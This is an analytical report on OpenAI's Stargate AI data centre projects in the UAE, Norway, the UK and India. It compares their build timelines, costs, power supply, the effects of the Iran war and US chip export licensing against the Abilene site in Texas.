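# Stargate outside the United States: the data centre projects in the UAE, Norway, the UK and India

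## What was planned abroad, and the US cost and speed to measure it by

Stargate is OpenAI's programme for building the data centres that train and run its AI models. OpenAI announced it on 21 January 2025 as a $500 billion private investment in the United States. Its partners included the investment firms SoftBank, from Japan, and MGX, from Abu Dhabi, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. The cloud company Oracle took on much of the hardware. In April 2026, *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, listed seven American sites with more than 9 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity in total. Epoch AI tracks such projects through satellite images, permits and company statements. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

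OpenAI took Stargate abroad through OpenAI for Countries, which it launched in May 2025. It offered to help governments get AI capacity in their own countries, in coordination with the US government, and aimed for ten partnerships in the first phase. The first was with the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a deal for a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati funding for Stargate sites in the United States. Plans for Norway, the United Kingdom and India followed within a year.

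In most of these projects OpenAI is the tenant. Somebody else owns the land and the power connection, a builder puts up the halls and the cooling, and somebody buys the GPUs, the computing chips, which are the largest single cost. The customer that commits to rent the finished data centre is called the offtaker, and its contract lets the builder borrow. At Abilene in Texas, the first Stargate site, the infrastructure company Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

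Abu Dhabi has a similar division of labour, led by the state-backed AI company G42. mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the official Emirati account, names G42 as builder, OpenAI and Oracle as operators and Nvidia as chip supplier. G42 also pays for the buildings, as IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reported. In Norway the builder is Nscale, a London neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out GPUs), which planned to own the site 50-50 with the Norwegian industrial group Aker.

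Capacity announced in a press release has to go through several stages before it operates. Before construction gets far, the site needs permits and a source of power, a customer has to commit to using the capacity, and lenders have to provide the money. Then the power comes on and the chips go in. Nvidia needs a US export licence to ship those chips to the UAE, but not to close allies such as Norway and the UK. Only megawatts that have power and chips and are in use count as operating capacity.

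The four plans were not equally firm when OpenAI announced them. In Abu Dhabi, the partners had settled the first 200 MW but not the remaining 800 MW, according to IEEE ComSoc. For Narvik in northern Norway, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* welcomes "the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", which is a weaker commitment than a signed lease. Nscale and Aker had committed about $500 million each for an initial 20 MW there, according to Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive ‘Stargate’ datacentre in Norway*. The wording is weaker still in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK*, which says the company "will explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs. In India, OpenAI's agreement with the Tata group started at 100 MW.

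| Plan | Announced | OpenAI's main partners | First phase | Stated maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE (Abu Dhabi) | May 2025 | G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank | 200 MW in 2026 | 1 GW |
| Norway (Narvik) | July 2025 | Nscale, Aker | 230 MW, with 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026 | 520 MW |
| UK (several sites, one in the north-east) | September 2025 | Nscale, Nvidia | Up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026 | 31,000 GPUs |
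| India | February 2026 | Tata group | 100 MW | 1 GW |

Only the UAE and India plans are stated in gigawatts, and the British plan is stated in chips rather than megawatts (MW). The Norwegian plan, which Nscale (2025) announced in the same terms as OpenAI, gives both power and chips, so it can be used to convert between them. It lists 230 MW for 100,000 GPUs, or about 2.3 kilowatts (kW) per GPU. Another Nscale project, a British site for Microsoft, has a similar ratio, with 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips in 50 MW, or 2.2 kW each.

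The rule is rough because it varies with the chip generation and with what the megawatts include. These figures are all for Nvidia's Blackwell generation of 2025 and 2026. IT power covers only the computing equipment, while facility power adds cooling, lighting and the rest of the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says facility power is typically 1.3 times IT power. Each Abilene building holds about 50,000 GPUs, which works out at 2.1 kW of IT power and about 3 kW of facility power per GPU.

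At 2.3 kW per GPU, the UK project's maximum of 31,000 GPUs would need about 70 MW, less than a single building at Abilene. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would hold about 87,000 GPUs, and the full gigawatt about 435,000.

### The American yardstick: Abilene

Abilene is the only US Stargate site with a long enough record to measure. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and the megawatt figures refer to IT power.

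| Date | Event | Operating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing starts for the first two buildings | 0 |
| June 2025 | Oracle begins delivering Nvidia GB200 racks | 0 |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 in full operation | 103 MW |
| 24 December 2025 | Building 2 | 206 MW |
| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 (estimate) | 412 MW |
| 10 September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6, which Oracle confirmed | 618 MW |
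| 1 November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 (estimate) | 824 MW |

The first building took about 16 months from bare ground and the whole campus about 29, at an estimated cost of $31.2 billion. The date for the last 206 MW is somewhat less certain, because Oracle gave none for buildings 7 and 8 and Epoch AI extrapolated one from the pace of an earlier building.

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), gives a shorter figure of 13 months for a first phase of 147 MW. That is closer to the time from land clearing to the first racks than to the time from land clearing to a building in full use. This report uses 16 months.

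Abilene had a head start on power. A 200 MW substation had been there since 2022, and after an enlargement in 2024 it could supply the first two buildings. Crusoe added gas turbines on the site. It applied for an air permit on 11 January 2025 and the Texas regulator granted it eleven days later, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note. By January 2026 Crusoe had finished 360 MW of its own generation, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. A developer without an existing substation or such a fast permit is unlikely to match Abilene's 16 months.

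Even so, Abilene ran later than outsiders had forecast. Epoch AI had expected it to pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026, but according to the later dates it did so only around the start of November. In April 2026, Epoch AI counted four buildings as operational, or 0.6 GW of facility power, while Oracle spoke of 200 MW. Buildings that look complete in satellite images can still be weeks or months from running, so satellite-based forecasts for Abu Dhabi need the same caution.

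The other six American sites had no operating capacity in April 2026. Two of them, both in Texas, were begun in the third quarter of 2025 and were expected to hand over their first buildings in late 2026. Most of the programme was due for completion at the end of 2028. At least three of the seven sites use on-site gas to avoid the queue for a grid connection. American plans also change. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but then moved that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900 MW site, and it later took OpenAI's place in Norway in much the same way.

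Most large sites of this kind are in the United States. The four largest by IT power in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* are there, with Abilene third behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 MW) and the Anthropic-Amazon campus in Indiana (1,037 MW). Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, used Epoch's data to report that more than 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction worldwide in July 2026, three of them in China. The best figure for the American share is for May 2025 and covers a wider class of site. The United States then had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

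### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to work out what decides where such data centres go. They modelled the same imaginary 100 MW site in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the UK and the US. In each case, a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Microsoft or Google) builds the site from scratch, fills it with GB200 chips and pays for it from its own cash.

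For each country, the model adds up the cost of servers, construction, cooling, on-site generation, electricity, maintenance, staff and tax. It compares this total with twelve years of rental income plus a final value of eight times average yearly earnings, discounting everything to the present at about 6 percent a year after inflation. The model assumes the same income in every country. A GB200 earns $10 an hour at first and is in use 70 percent of the time, its rental price falls as newer chips appear, and the owner replaces it after four years. The model covers two versions of the site in each country, one that waits for a grid connection and one that runs on gas until the connection arrives, and the published results average the two.

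On these assumptions, the American site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. A three-month delay reduces that by $178 million, and a one-year delay by $543 million. Doubling the price of electricity reduces it by $441 million, losing the usual state tax incentives by $338 million, and a 20 percent tariff on servers, partly passed on to the buyer, by $172 million.

Most of the estimated cost of delay comes from the discount rate. Opening a year late postpones twelve years of income, and postponing $10 billion by one year at 6 percent costs about $570 million, which is nearly the whole modelled loss. A builder with more expensive capital would lose more, about $900 million at 10 percent. The cost doesn't rise evenly with the length of the delay, because the model counts money in whole years. A six-month delay costs $353 million, well over half the cost of a one-year delay. The authors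 attribute this to chip purchases that slip into the next accounting year.

The model also leaves out some losses. A developer that gets its chips late also finishes its next AI model late, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that this can compound into fewer customers and weaker research. If a project relies on borrowed money, interest builds up during the delay and the deal can collapse. These financing risks matter more for Nscale than for Microsoft.

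Cheap power is Narvik's main attraction, but it saves relatively little. In Epoch AI's cost model, a typical American site costs $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of IT power. Even free electricity would save only about $0.6 million of that, or 7 percent, based on the model's inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment at 71 percent of capacity, and 14 percent extra for cooling and other overheads). High electricity prices can matter more. British industrial prices are about three times American ones, and tripling the price in the American version of the Carnegie model would add about $880 million, as much as an eighteen-month delay.

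### How the countries rank

The UAE ranks first, with a site there worth 3.5 percent more than the same one in the United States. The US is second, followed by Finland and Canada, with India fifth and Germany last. The order follows estimated time to power, which here means the months from project approval to the first running chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 22 months for the UAE, 24 for the US, 34 for the UK, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany.

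Small changes in those months reshuffle the list:

| Change to the timeline | Effect on rank |
|---|---|
| US nine months faster | US rises from second to first |
| US one year slower | US falls from second to fifth |
| India one year faster | India rises from fifth to second |
| UAE eighteen months slower | UAE falls from first to fourth |

Two further scenarios account for the Iran war, which the main ranking leaves out. A six-month delay with more expensive construction and insurance would leave the UAE 1.7 percent behind the United States. A one-year delay with even higher costs would leave it 7.8 percent behind and in sixth place.

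The UAE's two-month lead over the US depends on an adjustment described in the study's second appendix. The study used Epoch AI data on 20 US projects with usable dates. Sites with their own power took 13 months on average, and sites on the grid took 25. The study raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues have grown since and the sample may favour unusually fast projects. The correction is reasonable, but without it the US average would be 19 months and the US would be faster than the UAE.

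The Emirati figure of 22 months has a worse problem, because it depends largely on Epoch AI's forecast for Stargate UAE itself. The median forecast is that a first phase of 1.4 GW will be finished by January 2028. The figure therefore cannot serve as independent evidence that Stargate UAE is fast. The paper reports moderate-to-high confidence in its American estimates and moderate-to-low confidence in all the others.

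India's estimate of 39 months for a grid-connected site relies on two projects by the data centre company Colt, in Mumbai and Chennai, which took about three and a half years each. Elsewhere in the study, Colt's Mumbai site takes six years, counted from the purchase of the land. The starting point makes a large difference, and the model leaves out site selection and early planning because companies rarely publish those dates. It also leaves out India's new twenty-year tax holiday for foreign firms that use local data centres, because the terms were still unclear. For a site that qualified, the holiday could be worth more than half a billion dollars, about the cost of a year's delay, and in an optimistic case it would put India ahead of the United States. State support on that scale can offset the financial cost of delay, but it does not bring the chips into use any earlier.

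Norway is not among the ten countries. The closest comparison is Finland, which is third or fourth in the ranking and has a cool climate, plentiful wind power and permits that run in parallel. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list Norway as one of four Nordic countries that offer some mix of low-tax energy, fast permits and grid investment, but that is not enough to estimate a figure in months for Norway.

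The UK figure of 34 months is the average of a quick route with on-site power and a slow one through the grid, where a connection takes about three years in Scotland and five or more in the rest of the country. The government hopes its AI Growth Zones, one of which includes the Stargate UK site at Cobalt Park in the north-east, will cut up to five years from that wait. An extreme case in the same region, a 720 MW data centre in Northumberland, is due to open in 2030 and reach full size in 2036, according to its planning documents.

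Demand matters more than all of this. In the model, a 5 percent rise in rental income adds about 8.5 percent to the site's value, more than twice the UAE's whole advantage over the United States. A tenant who stays and pays is therefore worth more to a builder than a good location, but the model assumes the site will have such a tenant.

### Is the UAE cheaper to build in?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, had already compared the two leading countries, the UAE and the United States, on cost alone. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* estimates that a hypothetical 100 MW data centre would cost a similar amount to build and run in either country. Constructing the building costs more in the United States, and permits take longer. But the US has cheaper energy, despite the Gulf's reputation, as well as a natural environment better suited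 to the machines and a large domestic industry with experience of building data centres.

If the totals are right, lower cost does not explain why American companies are going to Abu Dhabi. GovAI suggests they may be drawn by subsidies, expect costs to fall, want the business that the investment opens up, or be hedging against delays at home. The estimate is provisional, because nobody had yet built a data centre above 100 MW in the UAE and there was none to measure. The comparison also leaves out any difference in how long very large sites wait for a grid connection.

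The Carnegie ranking includes speed, which GovAI could not cover, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues had to take their figures for it from a forecast. Speed accounts for most of the UAE's 3.5 percent lead in their model. Neither study finds a large cost advantage for the UAE, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite the GovAI result as support. They credit the Emirati state with the power to speed up projects, since officials can order state-owned utilities to put AI sites first, while an American developer has to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners. But neither comparison can show how much time this saves at the scale of Stargate UAE. The Carnegie model also leaves out the months a site in the UAE may spend waiting for an export licence, and it assumes a rich owner paying in cash, which describes Microsoft or Google better than Nscale.

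## Abu Dhabi: construction, power, state money and war

The Abu Dhabi project has a rich owner. G42, which leads it, is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor, also backs G42.

Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster inside the UAE-US AI Campus, a planned 5 GW of data centres on 10 square miles (26 square kilometres). President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025, and Stargate UAE was announced a week later. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus's computing is reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, who could serve nearly half the world's population from there. The other 4 GW had no named tenants. In October 2025 a G42 official said the company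 was "in deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers about that capacity, as Maccioni reported for Reuters.

| Company | Role in Stargate UAE |
|---|---|
| G42 | Leads the project and probably owns the chips |
| Khazna | G42's data centre subsidiary, which develops and builds the site |
| OpenAI | Operates the cluster with Oracle and uses it |
| Oracle | Operates the cluster with OpenAI |
| Nvidia | Supplies the GB300 chips |
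| Cisco | Supplies networking and security |
| SoftBank | Partner, with no specific task in the launch statement |

The chips' ownership is an inference in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, not something the partners have announced.

Khazna is the country's dominant data centre company, but it had never built anything like Stargate UAE. In October 2024 it had 360 MW of capacity and about 74 percent of the market, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's Khazna unveils UAE's largest data centre* (2024). Stargate UAE alone would be nearly three times as large as that total. Its equipment also needs far more power per rack. Khazna's data centres in Abu Dhabi average about 8 kW per rack, according to S&P Global (2025), while a rack of 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kW.

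### The first 200 megawatts

Epoch AI dates the land clearing for the first two buildings, of 100 MW each, to 9 June 2025, less than four weeks after the unveiling. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* reported that by mid-October Khazna had bought all the equipment with long delivery times and was receiving the first mechanical systems. Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, said then that the full gigawatt would be ready within three years, which means by October 2028.

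Al Naqbi also said that building "the first operational campus" would take the next 18 to 24 months, which would put completion between April and October 2027. That is hard to reconcile with G42's promise of 200 MW in 2026, unless he meant more than the first two buildings.

Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, told a conference in December 2025 that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. More than 5,000 people were working on the site, and they had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete. A satellite image from 16 November shows both buildings partly constructed, but Epoch AI found no clear evidence in it that work on any others had begun.

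In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* gave the date as "before the end of this year". In early September, Khazna said it was on track to deliver in the fourth quarter, according to *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, a Bloomberg article by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues. That was a quarter later than Al Mubarak's date, but still within the year promised at the launch.

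| Date given in | By | First 200 MW ready | Months from unveiling, at the latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The partners | 2026 | 19.5 |
| December 2025 | Mubadala's chief executive | Third quarter of 2026 | 16.5 |
| September 2026 | Khazna | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 19.5 |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI (forecast) | 1 December 2026 | 18.5 |

As of 5 December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed that any of this capacity is operating. Khazna's September statement is the most recent in which the builder promised a date. On 23 November, Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, with 0 MW in operation. Epoch AI's date of 1 December is a forecast, and its newest satellite image was a year old.

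OpenAI's models already run on GPUs inside the UAE. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a government pilot that uses the models through OpenAI's local service. The pilot is not evidence that Stargate UAE is running, because the article does not identify the data centres and, by Al Mubarak's count, the country had a couple of thousand advanced chips before the new site was ready.

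Khazna's word "deliver" could also mean handing over a finished, powered building before the chips are in it. At Abilene, the first building took about three months to reach full operation after the first racks arrived. A handover in late December could therefore mean the site starts operating in 2027.

If the builder meets its latest schedule and the full 200 MW is running by the end of December, Abu Dhabi will have taken about 19.5 months from the unveiling and just under 19 from the start of land clearing. The American site in Abilene took almost exactly as long to bring its first 206 MW into operation.

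Khazna's record elsewhere suggests that it could take longer. In October 2024 the company expected to open a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, by the third quarter of 2025. That site is now due in December 2026, more than a year late. Epoch AI judged in November 2025 that the Abu Dhabi buildings were three to six months behind the one in Ajman but progressing faster, and it expects both sites to finish at the same time. If the gap has not closed, the first 200 MW would come online between March and June 2027, 22 to 25 months after the unveiling.

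The date for the full gigawatt is even less certain. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, construction of eight more buildings starts simultaneously in December 2025 and takes a year and a half, bringing the cluster to 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027. Its median estimate of January 2028 allows for staggered starts. That would be 31 months after land clearing, within the range of 1 to 3.6 years that Epoch AI found for reaching a gigawatt at the sites it tracks. But without a newer image, the forecast rests on the assumption that work on those eight buildings began at around the right time.

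### Power for the campus

The site is to run on a mix of nuclear, solar and natural gas, according to the launch statement on mohamedbinzayed.ae, which doesn't give a share for each. The likely supplier is the Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), the utility that procures Abu Dhabi's power and water. It already supplies Khazna's AUH6 data centre in the emirate, where solar supports 7.2 MW of the load, according to S&P Global. AI chips run through the night, so without a great deal of storage, most of the supply after dark would have to come from gas and nuclear plants.

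IT Business Net's company press release *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) estimates how much electricity the campus would use. It takes the roughly 196 MW needed by the 100,000 GB300 chips planned for the first phase and adds 18 percent for cooling and other overheads. It then compares the result with the UAE's total demand in 2025, which the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put at 173 terawatt-hours (TWh).

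| | IT power | Power including cooling | Electricity per year at full load | Share of UAE demand in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 200 MW | 236 MW | 2.1 TWh | 1.2% |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 1.18 GW | 10.3 TWh | 6% |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 5.9 GW | 51.7 TWh | 30% |

*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) gives a lower figure for the whole campus, a quarter of current demand. The difference could come from whether the 5 GW includes cooling. If it does, running the campus at full load all year takes 44 TWh, or 25 percent of demand. If the 5 GW covers only the computing equipment, the share is 30 percent, and higher if cooling in the desert takes more than the 18 percent in the press release. However, no data centre runs at full load all year. At 70 percent of full load, the campus would use about a fifth of the country's 2025 demand.

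The UAE's average load in 2025 was about 20 GW, so the first phase is a small addition. The full campus would need the equivalent of several new power stations. Wood Mackenzie expects all the country's data centres together to use just over 6 TWh in 2030, and EWEC has used a similar figure in its planning, according to IT Business Net. Stargate UAE alone would use 7.2 TWh a year at 70 percent load. Either the forecasters expect much of the cluster to open after 2030, or they have not counted it.

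In November 2026, investors completed the financing of Taweelah C, a new 2.6 GW gas-fired power plant in Abu Dhabi, according to Enerdata's *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close* (2026). EWEC is one of the parties. The plant will open too late to supply the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. It could supply the whole of Stargate UAE twice over, but not the full 5 GW campus, and other customers in the emirate will want some of its output too.

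The Taweelah C power station will cost $2.1 billion, or about $0.8 billion per gigawatt before fuel. Epoch AI puts the cost of the 1 GW Stargate cluster at $37.9 billion. A state that can afford the data centres will have little trouble paying for the power stations, but building them in time is harder.

### What state ownership changes

Published costs for Stargate UAE range from $10 billion to $38 billion, and most of the difference is probably the chips. Khazna's chief executive said in 2024 that construction costs $8 million to $12 million per megawatt, which comes to $8 billion to $12 billion for a gigawatt. The partners' figure of up to $10 billion, which IT Business Net cites, therefore looks like the price of the buildings. Reuters gives $30 billion, and Epoch AI gives $37.9 billion including the chips. The first 200 MW would cost about $2 billion on Khazna's figures and $7.6 billion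 on Epoch AI's.

State money let G42 start before the usual conditions were in place, when an outside lender might well have waited. G42 was clearing land within a month of the unveiling. Maccioni noted that four months later the campus deal was still not final because of American security concerns about the UAE's ties to China.

Land and permits are easier to get too. Another Khazna data centre, AUH4 in Abu Dhabi, stands on government-owned land, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi*. Sheikh Tahnoon controls G42 and chairs the government's council on AI, so officials are unlikely to keep the project waiting long. Nobody has published a permit history for the campus like the one for Abilene, so it is unknown how many months this saved.

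Ownership did not keep the Ajman site on schedule, and it does not remove the need for American chips or customers. Winston Ma, an AI investor and professor at New York University, told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers, such projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Khazna replied that it had seen no slowdown in demand. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft has committed to a 200 MW expansion through Khazna. The first phase of Stargate UAE is also 200 MW, but it is a separate project.

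OpenAI's commitment is harder to judge. Fattah and colleagues reported that the first phase of the campus was no longer called Stargate, at a time when OpenAI was pulling back from other foreign sites. OpenAI said only that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE.

Abu Dhabi also has influence over OpenAI as an investor. Abu Dhabi's MGX, one of Stargate's original partners, also backs Khazna. In October 2026 OpenAI was in talks with MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock about raising $30 billion, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 2 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Abu Dhabi for the signing of four agreements. One commits OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to bringing OpenAI's models to the country's government, businesses and schools over five years. Under another, Mubadala will use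 AI to analyse investments.

OpenAI's funding round shrank during the talks. On 3 November, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) put it at $20 billion to $30 billion. Three days later, *UAE investors to become the largest backers of OpenAI's new round*, from the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reported that OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion in two parts at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first hoping for as much as $1.5 trillion. An Emirati group that included MGX was expected to invest billions, more than any other investor, while SoftBank was discussing only hundreds of millions.

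On 7 November the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad published *OpenAI completes an $11 billion financing deal* (2026). The deal may have been the first of the two parts, but neither that nor the Emirati share is confirmed.

If the UAE did become the round's largest investor, OpenAI would have a reason to stay in Abu Dhabi that it lacked in Britain and Norway. Fattah and colleagues argue more generally that Gulf money has made it harder for technology companies to break ties with the region. The war has strained Gulf budgets but has not removed the basic case for building there, according to the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*. MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July 2026, five months into the war.

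### The Iranian attacks and the redesign

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Iran responded by launching missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Emirati officials had begun reviewing their AI infrastructure plans soon after the first attacks, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

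In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. It showed a map of the supposed site and the words "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two sources told Reuters that the actual site, whose location had not been public, is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war.

Fattah and colleagues reported that construction continued, with extra protection for workers at the height of the war. The danger continued after the spring. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain after Iran claimed to have hit them, and the United States and Iran exchanged new strikes around the start of September.

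On 11 September Reuters reported that the UAE was revising the plan for the 5 GW campus. Its six sources included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase was expected to go ahead on the original site with some protection against air attack, and the later phases would be spread out. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground, and the most sensitive ones, such as those for military data, inside mountains. The redesign also included drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and more backup power.

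G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review for security and resilience. The first phase could stay on schedule while the plan for the other phases changes, so this statement is consistent with the report. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how much the changes would affect costs and timelines.

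Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells blast-proof panels, estimates that perimeter walls, protection for servers and similar measures add about 5 to 7 percent to building costs. On $10 billion of buildings, that is $500 million to $700 million. The estimate does not cover air defences or tunnels, which could cost much more.

Dispersal could add more delay than the walls, because each site would need its own land and power connection, while a single campus can share them. The mountains that Reuters mentions are in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, emirates with their own rulers, where Abu Dhabi's government would have less direct control over land and permits. Smaller sites might be easier for the grid to supply, and an attack on one would leave the others running. But the six-month war delay in the Carnegie model would be enough for the UAE to lose its lead.

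## US export licences for the Abu Dhabi chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who in the UAE may receive the most powerful AI chips and the servers built around them, including the Nvidia GB300 systems planned for Stargate UAE. The exporter applies for a licence and must identify the buyer and the end users. BIS can attach conditions on security, reporting and access. Transferring the chips between companies inside the UAE can also require a licence.

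Whether a shipment needs a licence depends mainly on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups and requires licences for shipments to three of them (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The three groups are countries that raise national security concerns, countries that raise missile concerns and countries under an arms embargo. The UAE was in the missile group until July 2026.

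### From near-ban to framework

In late 2023 the Biden administration expanded its chip controls, which effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Both countries had close technology ties with Chinese firms, and American officials feared that chips would reach China through them, according to ECFR's *Trump’s AI thaw*.

G42 responded by cutting its Chinese ties. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out purchases from Huawei, which had supplied some of its servers (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and gained a board seat and audit rights. The Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE that year. In return, G42 had to break with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. G42 also obtained its own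 licences to buy Nvidia chips.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule. It extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies had the easiest access, while countries under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could get none of these chips. Most other countries, including the UAE, faced limits on how many they could get.

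On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The administration told officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, but had not formally repealed it as of July 2026, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). For the UAE, this lifted the planned quantity limits but left the older licence requirement in place.

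The US-UAE framework followed on 15 May. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the UAE promised to prevent the diversion of American technology, and the two governments agreed to tighten checks on the customers who use the computing power. The best-known figure for the deal is 500,000 advanced chips a year until 2027, with one-fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building in the UAE. It comes from a Bloomberg report that Fortune published as *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) while the two sides were still negotiating.

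### The wait for licences

In June 2025 American officials had still not settled the security conditions or how to enforce the agreement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. The first licences came in October, after the UAE agreed to invest an unspecified amount in the United States. They covered only American companies such as Oracle, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported.

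On 19 November, just over six months after the framework, the US Department of Commerce allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. It gave Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, the same allowance. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) attributes the delay to the Commerce Department, which reportedly held back approvals to press the UAE on its investment pledges, and to concerns in the State Department and among members of Congress about the UAE's links with China. Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst quoted by Semafor, suggested that the administration may simply have been short of staff time.

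### What the approvals amount to in megawatts

G42's November licence covered 35,000 chips, which need about 80 MW at about 2.3 kW per GPU. That is two-fifths of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. Just Security equates the chips with a 100 MW data centre, which would be half of the first phase. Its figure may be higher because it includes cooling.

| | GPUs | Power at 2.3 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| G42's approval of November 2025 | 35,000 | 80 MW |
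| First phase of Stargate UAE | 87,000 | 200 MW |
| G42's reported share of the ceiling, per year | 100,000 | 230 MW |
| All of Stargate UAE | 435,000 | 1 GW |
| Reported ceiling for the UAE, per year | 500,000 | 1.15 GW |
| Whole campus | 2.2 million | 5 GW |

The reported ceiling would therefore have allowed enough chips for more than one Stargate UAE a year. Filling the cluster from G42's share alone would have taken over four years, so the project's speed would have depended on which company's allowance the chips came from.

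It is unclear which licence covers the chips that Oracle and OpenAI will use, because the known approvals name companies rather than buildings. G42 probably owns the chips. Peng Xiao said in January 2026 that G42's first deliveries would bring the initial 200 MW online, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. But G42's licence covered about 52,000 fewer chips than 200 MW would need. The rest would have to come under Oracle's licence or under the new rule of July 2026, which removed the need for a licence.

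The wait probably delayed the first phase only a little. At Abilene's pace, Abu Dhabi would have needed its first racks around September to open in December 2026. G42 had a licence ten months before September, and the rest of the chips could ship without one from July. The number of chips that have arrived is unknown. Before the July rule, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size, according to Just Security.

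### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into the country group that includes close American allies. It cited the UAE's help in the Iran war and its status as a major defence partner. The change covers military equipment, commercial satellites and spacecraft as well as AI chips (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters, 2026).

For AI chips, however, the UAE did not get the full treatment of an ally. BIS kept the licence requirement and exempted a list of approved recipients:

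| Recipient in the UAE | Needs a licence for AI chips? | Approval expires |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | No date set |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No | 6 April 2027 |
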